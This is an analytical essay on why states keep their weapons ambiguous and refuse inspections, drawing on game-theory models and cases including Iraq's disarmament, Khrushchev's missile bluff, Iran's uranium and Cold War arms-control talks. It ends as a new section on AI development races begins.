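A rival that worries about weapons it cannot see may become more careful, but it may also attack a country that is weaker than it fears, or arm against a threat that does not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Between 1957 and 1961, it prepared for a large Soviet missile force, most of which Soviet leaders had claimed in speeches but not built.

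### Why states create the uncertainty

Fearon's account of war starts with one side knowing something the other does not. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain where such private information might come from. In their models, two states start with no secrets, decide how much to arm, and then bargain, knowing they will fight if they cannot agree. In a large class of such models, states have reason to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

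An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A country and its neighbour are dividing something worth 100. The country can secretly buy arms for 10 before the neighbour makes a single offer on how to divide it. A war would destroy 20 and leave the country with 55 if it is armed or 35 if it is not.

If the neighbour were sure the country was armed, it would offer 55. The country could then save 10 by not arming and still take the offer. If the neighbour were sure the country was unarmed, it would offer 35. The country could then buy arms and fight for 55, keeping 45 after paying for the arms. Neither belief can last, so the country has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, it arms half the time and the neighbour makes the low offer half the time. They fight in one case out of four, when the neighbour makes the low offer to an armed country.

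An armed country gains nothing in this example by proving its strength, because the neighbour would offer only the 55 the country could get by fighting. If the neighbour could always see the arms, the country would buy them every time and the two would never fight. Secrecy therefore halves the arming but causes some wars. Meirowitz and Sartori think such incentives help explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

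### Attacking without evidence

The earlier example of preventive war took the rival's growth as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. These investments take time to produce weapons, which gives a stronger opponent an opportunity to attack first.

If a state can see perfectly whether a weaker rival is investing in a weapons programme, the two stay at peace. The weaker state knows that its rival would attack before the programme was finished, so it does not start one. If the stronger state might miss the programme, the weaker one may be tempted to build the weapons secretly and reveal them once they are finished. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

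How suspicious the stronger state must be before a preventive attack is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose it would lose 100 if a programme succeeded and 5 if it attacked, whether or not a programme existed. The attack is then worthwhile if the chance of a programme is above 5 percent. If it would lose 60 by attacking, the chance would have to be above 60 percent.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) use this reasoning in *What Caused the Iraq War?* to explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. American leaders expected to defeat Iraq fairly easily, whereas North Korea could have done great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also made American leaders more afraid of what might follow if Iraq got a bomb, including that it might give one to terrorists. They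 became willing to act on even a small chance of such a threat, an attitude often called the "one percent doctrine" and attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney.

On this account, secret programmes in some states endanger states that have none. A rival cannot tell whether a state is hiding a programme, and it will attack without finding out if its expected losses from attacking are small enough.

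### How better intelligence changes both sides' choices

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds spies and inspections to a similar conflict. A weak country secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by admitting inspectors. If it refuses inspection, the strong country gets an intelligence report, which is right with a known probability, and decides whether to attack.

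The strong country wants to attack only if the weak country has a bomb, but it would rather attack by mistake than leave a bomb alone. The weak country is one of two types, and the strong country cannot tell which. One type dislikes admitting inspectors but prefers it to being attacked. The other would rather be attacked than admit them, perhaps because its ruler would lose face or power.

In the paper's example, nine countries in ten are high-cost, all of them badly want a bomb, and the intelligence is right 80 percent of the time. Low-cost countries admit inspectors, while high-cost countries refuse them and build a bomb 82 percent of the time. Because refusing countries build bombs so often, there is still a 53 percent chance that one has a bomb even after a report of no bomb. The strong country therefore attacks after 37.5 percent of such reports, and some of the countries it attacks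 have no bomb, as the intelligence correctly indicated.

Applying the paper's formulas to the same example at other levels of accuracy gives the following results:

| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that a refusing country has built a bomb | Chance of attack on a refusing country without one | Chance of attack on any country | Does a low-cost country admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 84% | 78% | Yes |
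| 80% | 82% | 50% | 73% | Yes |
| 95% | 6% | 4% | 9% | No |

The change comes at an accuracy of about 86 percent. Above that level, a country that builds a bomb will probably be caught, so few try. The strong country knows this and treats even an alarming report with caution. At 95 percent accuracy, bombs are so rare that nearly half of alarming reports are false.

Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with Baliga and Sjöström's, in which ambiguity can reduce arming. They write that poorer intelligence never makes a bomb less likely in their own model, but their formulas show an exception. When the accuracy of intelligence rises from 60 to 80 percent, the strong country attacks less often after reports that find no bomb, which tempts more high-cost countries to build one.

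The two models differ mainly in what the attacker wants. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks countries that have no weapons, so doubt about whether a country is armed protects the unarmed ones. In this model, the attacker targets the weapons, so the same doubt puts unarmed countries in danger. A state considering ambiguity therefore has to know which kind of rival it faces.

Better intelligence on the strong country's side also helps the weak country, because the strong country attacks it less often. Jelnov and colleagues suggest the weak country might even want to leak information to its rival's spies. When the intelligence is very good, low-cost countries refuse inspectors, since they are unlikely to be attacked anyway and a refusal then reveals less about them.

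The model assumes that both sides know how accurate the intelligence is and that the weak country cannot deceive the strong one, but Israel deceived American visitors at Dimona for years. The model also does not account for a strong country that trusts its intelligence too much, which is an important omission in the case of Iraq.

### How Iraq disarmed and failed to prove it

The United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It also made the lifting of economic sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission called UNSCOM inspected everything else.

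Saddam Hussein secretly gave up his weapons. In 1991 he ordered officials to destroy them and cover up evidence of past work on them, apparently expecting a short and simple inspection. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." This account comes from *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on the attempts to disarm Iraq, which draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings and other records that American-led forces captured in 2003.

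Inspectors kept finding things that Iraq had left out of its declarations. Because Iraq had destroyed many weapons without witnesses, it later had trouble proving that they were gone. In August 1995, Kamil defected to Jordan and told inspectors that Iraq had no weapons left. Saddam feared that Kamil had revealed everything, so he admitted much more about the old programmes. His admissions were largely true, but they confirmed that Iraq had been lying for four years.

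The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. The United States invaded on 20 March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

### Why Saddam did not remove the doubt

The best-known explanation for Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons is that he used doubt to deter enemies, a view Baliga and Sjöström also adopted. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, US government investigators led by Charles Duelfer found that the ambiguity was deliberate and meant mainly to deter Iran. The Arms Control Association reported Duelfer's testimony that Saddam thought chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran in the 1980s. Saddam also believed that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the United States from overthrowing him after the Gulf War.

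Much of the direct evidence comes from prisoners. According to the National Security Archive, Saddam confirmed when questioned after his capture that Iraq had tried to maintain ambiguity as part of its defence. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, gave a similar account to American military researchers led by Kevin Woods. He recalled Saddam telling senior colleagues that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refusing to remove all doubt because this might encourage Israel to attack.

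Both men were explaining a disaster afterward, and Saddam had reason to present a failure as a strategy. Iraq also repeatedly told the UN that it had no banned weapons, which seems inconsistent with trying to frighten Iran, although Saddam may have counted on Iran not to believe it. RFE/RL adds that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons. That could have been part of a strategy, or Saddam could simply have told his officers very little.

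Another explanation is that Saddam was protecting himself. After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began to search for the people and offices that had hidden the weapons programmes. Many of them belonged to the organisations that guarded Saddam, so a search for documents could also reveal how he moved and who protected him. This helps explain the fear of overthrow that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The evidence for this explanation includes papers from Iraq's Special Security Organization, interviews with former inspectors and a recording, probably from June 1996, in which Saddam and his commanders discuss the inspections. His fear was reasonable, since American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. But the explanation fits the late 1990s much better than 1991, when Iraq was already hiding its past work and UNSCOM had not yet begun searching Saddam's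 security services.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation for the whole period. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted while it denied its past programmes, but each new admission showed that it had lied before, which also made sanctions relief less likely. Saddam also could not rely on his subordinates to carry out his decisions. They had hidden documents and equipment for years, and those ordered to cooperate had to wonder whether he would punish them for what they disclosed.

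In the seminar *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) discussed the last months before the Iraq War, when Iraqi officials disagreed about what to disclose. Admitting past deception might have strengthened the American case for invading. The regime also had much more trouble making its own people cooperate than outsiders realised at the time. Her account draws on Iraqi sources and evidence from the UN inspectors.

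*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on her argument but puts more blame on the United States. In August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and other weapons and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". He increasingly believed that sanctions would stay whatever he did. After 1998 he was largely right, because American policy was openly to remove him. The chapter found no new evidence for deterrence by doubt. It argues that Iraqi officials were hiding their past from the Americans, and that bringing in Iran and Israel needlessly complicates the story.

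### How far the explanations conflict

The hypothetical inspector described earlier, who reveals only whether a state has weapons, helps separate these explanations. Saddam should have turned this inspector away if he wanted Iran to believe he might still have weapons. If he was protecting his bodyguards or hiding old lies, he should have welcomed the inspector, who would learn about neither. Deterrence by doubt therefore conflicts with the other two explanations on this point, but those two can both be true. For example, an official might have hidden a file because it named Saddam's guards and also contradicted an earlier declaration.

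Saddam could also have had different motives at different times. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of Duelfer's 2004 report, concludes that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. A ruler with those aims might mainly want the inspectors to finish, but see some benefit in leaving Iran unsure. That combination seems the most likely, because the records from the time show officials worrying about sanctions and American attacks, while the case for deterrence by doubt depends heavily on what prisoners said later.

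If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq is a poor example of deliberate ambiguity. The ambiguity began with a choice Saddam made in 1991, but by 2002 he may have been unable to show that he had disarmed even if he had decided to, because the weapons and many of the records were gone and few people outside Iraq believed his officials. Other states that expect to clear up doubts about their weapons at the last moment could face the same problem.

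This is also a problem for the model with spies and inspections, in which a country that admits inspectors proves at once that it has no bomb and is then safe from attack. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam was a high-cost ruler who refused inspections because he expected to survive any attack. But he did readmit inspectors in 2002. They could not quickly prove that he had no bomb, and he had little reason to think that proof would satisfy Washington.

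### Whether the invasion was a reasonable mistake

Debs and Monteiro regard the invasion as a mistake that a rational government could have made. They quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that no one could responsibly have concluded at the time that the programmes had ceased. On their account, the United States demanded conclusive evidence of disarmament, the inspections gave ambiguous results, and war seemed preferable to the risk that the programmes were continuing.

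The political scientist David Lake disagrees. He thinks self-delusion on both sides did much to cause the war. In his view, American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and made too little effort to learn what a war would cost, while Saddam misjudged American determination. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational. He hoped that France or Russia would prevent an invasion and, if they did not, that American casualties would turn the public against it.

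The timing of the invasion supports Lake's argument. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States attacked less than two weeks later, while its information was improving and the inspectors were asking for more time. By Debs and Monteiro's own reasoning, better information should have made war less likely. They also admit that their approach cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so disastrous, and much of the decision to invade depended on that belief.

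Ambiguity was therefore only part of the cause. It allowed officials who already wanted a war to argue that Iraq was hiding something, and it left those who doubted this unable to prove otherwise. A government less eager to attack might have seen the same evidence and waited.

### The Soviet missile bluff

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then greatly exaggerated the country's missile force. In November 1959, for example, he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

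These were bluffs that depended on secrecy. In 1955 the Soviet government rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, under which each country would have let the other photograph it from the air. American U-2 spy planes flew over Soviet territory anyway from 1956, but they photographed only a small part of it. The photographs showed no large missile force, but there could have been one in the areas they didn't cover. The flights stopped in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

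American intelligence estimates show how far the uncertainty allowed guesses to rise, and how quickly they fell once better evidence arrived:

| Date of estimate | What American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had or would have |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
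| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs ready to fire. The evidence came mainly from Corona, a series of American spy satellites that first returned photographs in August 1960 and soon covered most of the places where missiles could be.

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the result public. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use by striking first. He did not mention the satellites. Khrushchev had been relying on his supposed strength in the ongoing dispute over Berlin, and Gilpatric's speech warned him that the US government knew he was weaker than he claimed.

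By then the bluff had helped produce the forces Khrushchev had most reason to fear. After Sputnik, Congress pressed for more missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind. As president, he sped up work in early 1961 on Minuteman missiles and on submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

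Khrushchev's speeches were only partly responsible for the American missile buildup. Kennedy's government decided to build large numbers of missiles after satellites had shown how few the Soviet Union had, partly because the air force wanted even more. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Satellites could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would build over the next five years.

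Khrushchev still had reason to hide his weakness. In September 1961, when the new estimate arrived, White House advisers studied whether a surprise attack could destroy the small Soviet force. Kennedy did not pursue the idea, but the advisers could hardly have taken it seriously if they had believed the Soviets had 200 missiles. The bluff may therefore have given the Soviet Union some protection while it lasted, although it led to a larger American arsenal afterwards.

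The exposure of Khrushchev's exaggerated missile claims left him weaker than before. In 1962 he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. After that attempt failed, the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building the large missile force he had claimed to have.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

Before June 2025, outsiders knew much about Iran's nuclear material. Iran had ended some of the IAEA's extra access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022, so the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium. In May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kg enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent a bomb normally requires. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg when it was attacked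 that June, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The attackers knew roughly how much uranium Iran had, but not whether its leaders would decide to make a bomb, or whether anyone would notice in time if they did.

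That fits Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war better than it fits a simple misjudgement of strength. Attacking had also become less risky, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon.

In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the inspectors left. Some returned in August, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. An agreement in September to restore wider access soon broke down. The IAEA still could not account for the uranium when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026.

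The uncertainty evidently did not prevent that war, which is not surprising because Iran cannot retaliate with uranium it has not yet made into a weapon. An attacker has reason to hold back if Iran might already have a finished bomb, but if the only doubt is where the uranium is, it has reason to attack before Iran can use it.

It is harder to say whether the uncertainty caused the war of 2026. President Trump's stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb suggests that it played a part, but the attackers had other reasons to want a weaker Iran, and governments often choose the public justification that sounds best. Historians needed Iraq's captured records to test the claims about Saddam, and they have no comparable records for the decisions of 2026.

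The missing uranium may have limited what force could achieve. Bombing can destroy a plant but cannot show that Iran has no material elsewhere, so the attackers could win militarily and still not know whether they had succeeded. In 2013, Debs and Monteiro argued that a limited strike was very unlikely to end Iran's programme and might intensify it.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam put more resources into a bomb and told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. Israel learned of the secret enrichment programme only in 1989. If the strikes on Iran have a similar effect, Iran will pursue its programme with more determination and hide it better. Iran could reduce suspicion by showing inspectors where its uranium is, but it would then have to worry that the next attack would be aimed there.

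## Why states refuse inspections even when they are complying

A state that has kept every agreement and gains nothing from its rival's doubt about its capabilities may still refuse inspectors because it fears that inspections would help an attacker. Iran might refuse for this reason. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain such refusals.

They start by asking why rivals rarely agree to spend less on their armed forces. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on them in 2016, and two rivals that both cut spending could end up with the same relative strength and more money. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because inspections could remove that fear.

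### The choice to be open or closed

The model has a country that might arm and a rival that wants to prevent it. In each round, the rival either offers to settle their disputes or acts against the country, for instance by attacking it or building up its own forces. The country decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail, and the rival may not notice if it does. Monitoring makes the rival more likely to notice, but it may also reveal information that would help the rival in a war.

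Without an agreement, the country stays closed and tries to arm, and the rival either tolerates this or acts against it. Coe and Vaynman point out that the country stays closed only to avoid giving the rival an advantage in a conflict, not to hide its attempt to arm, which the rival fully expects.

Under an agreement, a country's rival rewards it for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches the country cheating. Spies and satellites may be enough to enforce the agreement without the country's help. If they are not, the country has to admit inspectors, who must see enough to deter cheating but not so much that the rival would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

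The two requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the country gains 15 if it arms undetected and loses 10 if the rival catches it, and that the rival learns nothing without inspections. The country no longer benefits on average from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because the expected gain and the expected loss are then both 6.

Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth at most 50 to the rival, because the country would rather shut the inspectors out and arm than concede any more. Before any inspections, attacking is worth 36 to the rival. But each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of detection requires access that also reveals something about the country's defences, which makes an attack worth 3.5 more. At 40 percent detection, an attack is worth 50, and with any more access the rival would prefer to attack.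 The agreement needs 60 percent detection, so the two sides don't make one.

A narrower inspection might detect cheating just as well while revealing less about the country's defences. If each ten-point increase in the chance of detecting cheating raised the value of an attack by only 2, inspections would be safe up to a 70 percent chance of detection, and any chance from 60 to 70 percent would support an agreement.

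### Why an agreement is otherwise always possible

If inspections revealed nothing useful in war, attacking would remain worth 36 to the rival no matter how much its inspectors saw. Coe and Vaynman prove that the two sides could then always find an agreement that didn't require perfect detection. A stronger temptation to cheat would only raise the level of detection required. For example, if undetected arming brought the country 90 instead of 15, 90 percent detection would be enough, and the country could safely allow that much inspection.

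On this account, fear of cheating prevents agreements only because inspections are dangerous for the country that admits them. This holds even if that country could arm very quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. If inspectors see everything, the rival learns at once if the country breaks the agreement. The rival is then in the same race it would have faced without an agreement, so it has lost nothing by trying one, and both sides have saved money in the meantime.

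### Whether the result survives if doubt deters

Doubt about whether a country is armed cannot deter anyone in Coe and Vaynman's model. They assume that everyone learns at once when the country succeeds in arming, because the country wants to use its new strength in bargaining. They also assume that the country would already have revealed anything that helped it to reveal. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, armed countries may keep quiet, and unarmed ones benefit from the doubt.

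If doubt does protect the country, confirming that it has kept its promise not to arm helps an attacker. Suppose this confirmation makes an attack worth 20 more to the rival in the earlier example. The attack is then worth 56 before inspectors learn anything else, so even the narrowest inspection is unsafe. Even if the confirmation added only 5, the safe level for the narrower inspection would fall from 70 to 45 percent, too low for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's proof would still be valid but would not apply, because inspections would always reveal something useful in war.

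A narrower inspection can therefore solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe but not the one Baliga and Sjöström describe. A larger reward might not solve the second problem either, because the rival would have to keep providing the reward after learning that it could safely attack.

The model also fits cases like Iraq's less well than its authors suggest. In the model, a country that refuses inspectors either has an agreement that its rival can enforce with spies and satellites, or keeps trying to arm. Iraq had given up its weapons without such an agreement. Fear of what inspectors might learn can still explain why Iraq obstructed them, but the model doesn't explain why it had disarmed.

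### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. The naval treaties did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new one. Spies might miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but it would matter little.

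Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspectors could have kept track of both, as Allied officials had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain refused them.

British records show that a complying state may refuse inspections to hide its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that Britain could accept this only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help protect France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing them if it saw how low the stocks were. American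 officials worried instead that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The American worry fits Coe and Vaynman's model exactly. The British worry is closer to deliberate ambiguity, because Britain wanted other countries to keep overestimating its strength. But it didn't need them to doubt that it was complying with a limit. An inspector who reported only that British stocks were below an agreed level would not have revealed how small they were.

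### From the missile freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. In private, American officials did not want them either, partly because inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal American designs. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on each side to monitor the other without inspections.

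Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites. Analysts could count silos and submarines in satellite photographs, but not the missiles themselves, and SALT I limited what they could count. This explains the agreement's terms well but its timing less well, because American satellites had already photographed most possible Soviet missile sites by late 1961.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead emphasise a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so photographs of a launch site did not show which programme it served. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and Vaynman and Volpe think this had little to do with better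 satellites.

The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to reject the freeze, which Coe and Vaynman mention in a note. It had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By SALT I, it had largely caught up. The comparison shows that both governments wanted to avoid inspections, but it doesn't show that better monitoring made the agreement possible.

### The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

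The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover.

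As an agreement became more likely, the Americans began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Critics called the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed to monitor the gates of a single missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage, so American engineers designed a sensor to check the size of the second stage without opening the missile's canister. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials thought they would learn enough, at much less risk to their own secrets.

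Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected to inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mainly been meant to hide weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened the positions of Soviet officials, not ones the United States could have exploited in a war.

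The INF talks are the best evidence that a less revealing inspection can rescue an agreement, because the same two governments were negotiating over the same missiles throughout. But the Soviet leadership changed when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. At one point his negotiators offered to let inspectors inside the factory, when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gate. Some such offers were probably bluffs, but if others were sincere, a new American sensor can hardly explain them, and Gorbachev's wish for an agreement may have mattered more than the sensor.

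### What these cases can show

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study, including the conflict between Iraq and the United States, account for almost 40 percent of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much spending was caused by fear of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union would have kept large forces under any likely agreement, and Coe and Vaynman claim only that a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each setting.

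Case studies are good evidence that officials really had this fear. In 1951, for example, the CIA assessed which side would learn more from mutual inspections. It expected the United States to gain more general information, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought the Soviet Union would learn a lot about atomic research. The agency had little reason to write such an analysis for show. Public positions are less reliable evidence. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad.

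Much less is known about what Soviet leaders said in private, but their behaviour suggests that they did not object to inspections on principle. In 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, where inspectors could learn nothing about Soviet military secrets.

The cases are weaker evidence about how often the trade-off decides the outcome, because several things changed between the failed and successful talks in both Cold War pairs. Historians also have to judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said, and officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons had a motive to stress the danger of spying.

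It is also hard to say how much detection an agreement needs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept rather than the result of a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the minimum level of detection depends on what a state stands to gain or lose by cheating, but a politician who wants an agreement to fail can ask for more.

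### What makes inspections dangerous

Inspectors have to search more widely for a small weapon that a country can make quickly and in many places than for a battleship. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors can check production at a few large plants. They might have to visit many military bases to check the final step, which takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing.

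The danger of an inspection also depends on what else is at the site. A military base may hold many more military secrets than a civilian power station. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected an agreement that covered the bases, since access to them could have helped the United States choose targets. A government that already publishes a lot about its economy and armed forces has less to lose from any inspection than a secretive one.

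Vaynman and Volpe apply similar reasoning to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some extent, so they ask two more specific questions. One is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. They examined 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, which gave them 29 cases:

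| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

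Dual use alone does not prevent an agreement, as nuclear technology shows. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. The officials did not mention wider military risks, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

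Anti-satellite weapons are a harder case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. During talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove it was not one. By then satellites also supported armed forces and many civilian industries. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

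Vaynman and Volpe found only five cases of a widely used technology whose military versions were hard to tell from its civilian ones. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective system of verification. They expected this result, but they classified the technologies themselves, knowing which ones governments had managed to limit. Vaynman also co-wrote the earlier theory, so the study is less independent support for it than another team's work would be.

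Better monitoring technology does not always make inspections safer. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can help a government spy as well as check an agreement. Satellites eased the problem in SALT I because they made inspectors unnecessary. The effect is less certain for a tool that lets inspectors infer more from the same visit. In the earlier example, such a tool would help if it detected more cheating without revealing more about the country's defences, but not if it did both. Daley raises the same concern about monitoring AI data centres.

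### A test for telling the motives apart

A rival can approximate the hypothetical inspector described earlier, who reveals only one fact, by offering a narrower inspection limited to the fact the two sides have agreed to check. If the state still refuses, it may be because it values doubt about that fact.

An offer of inspection has to specify exactly which fact the inspectors would report. In 1932, Britain could have let inspectors confirm that its stocks were below a limit, but not publish the amounts. If a rival had offered only inspections that published the amounts, it might have concluded from Britain's refusal that Britain wanted to keep its compliance in doubt, when Britain wanted only to hide how little it had.

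A state's agreement to inspections is convincing only once the inspectors have done their work, since a government can safely accept a proposal it expects the other side to drop. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a cheating state will refuse, but so may an honest one that doubts the inspection is as narrow as its rival claims. Iraq had good reason for such distrust after the United States used UN inspections for spying. Daley suggests letting the inspected side check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

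The more states trust a narrower inspection, one that reveals only the agreed fact, the more a refusal suggests that a state wants to hide that fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states refuse ordinary inspections. Sixty are protecting other secrets, 20 benefit from doubt about the agreed fact, and 20 are cheating, so 40 percent want to hide that fact. If 30 of the 60 trust the narrower inspection and accept it, 70 states still refuse, and 57 percent of them want to hide the fact. If 54 of the 60 accept it, 46 states still refuse, and the share rises to 87 percent.

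## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

An AI developer that hides its progress is easier to criticise if openness would make everyone safer. Several models by economists and political scientists bear on whether it would. The danger in these models is an accident rather than an attack. Developers who fear losing a race may skimp on precautions, and the winner's AI may then cause a disaster that harms them all.

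### A race in which caution costs speed

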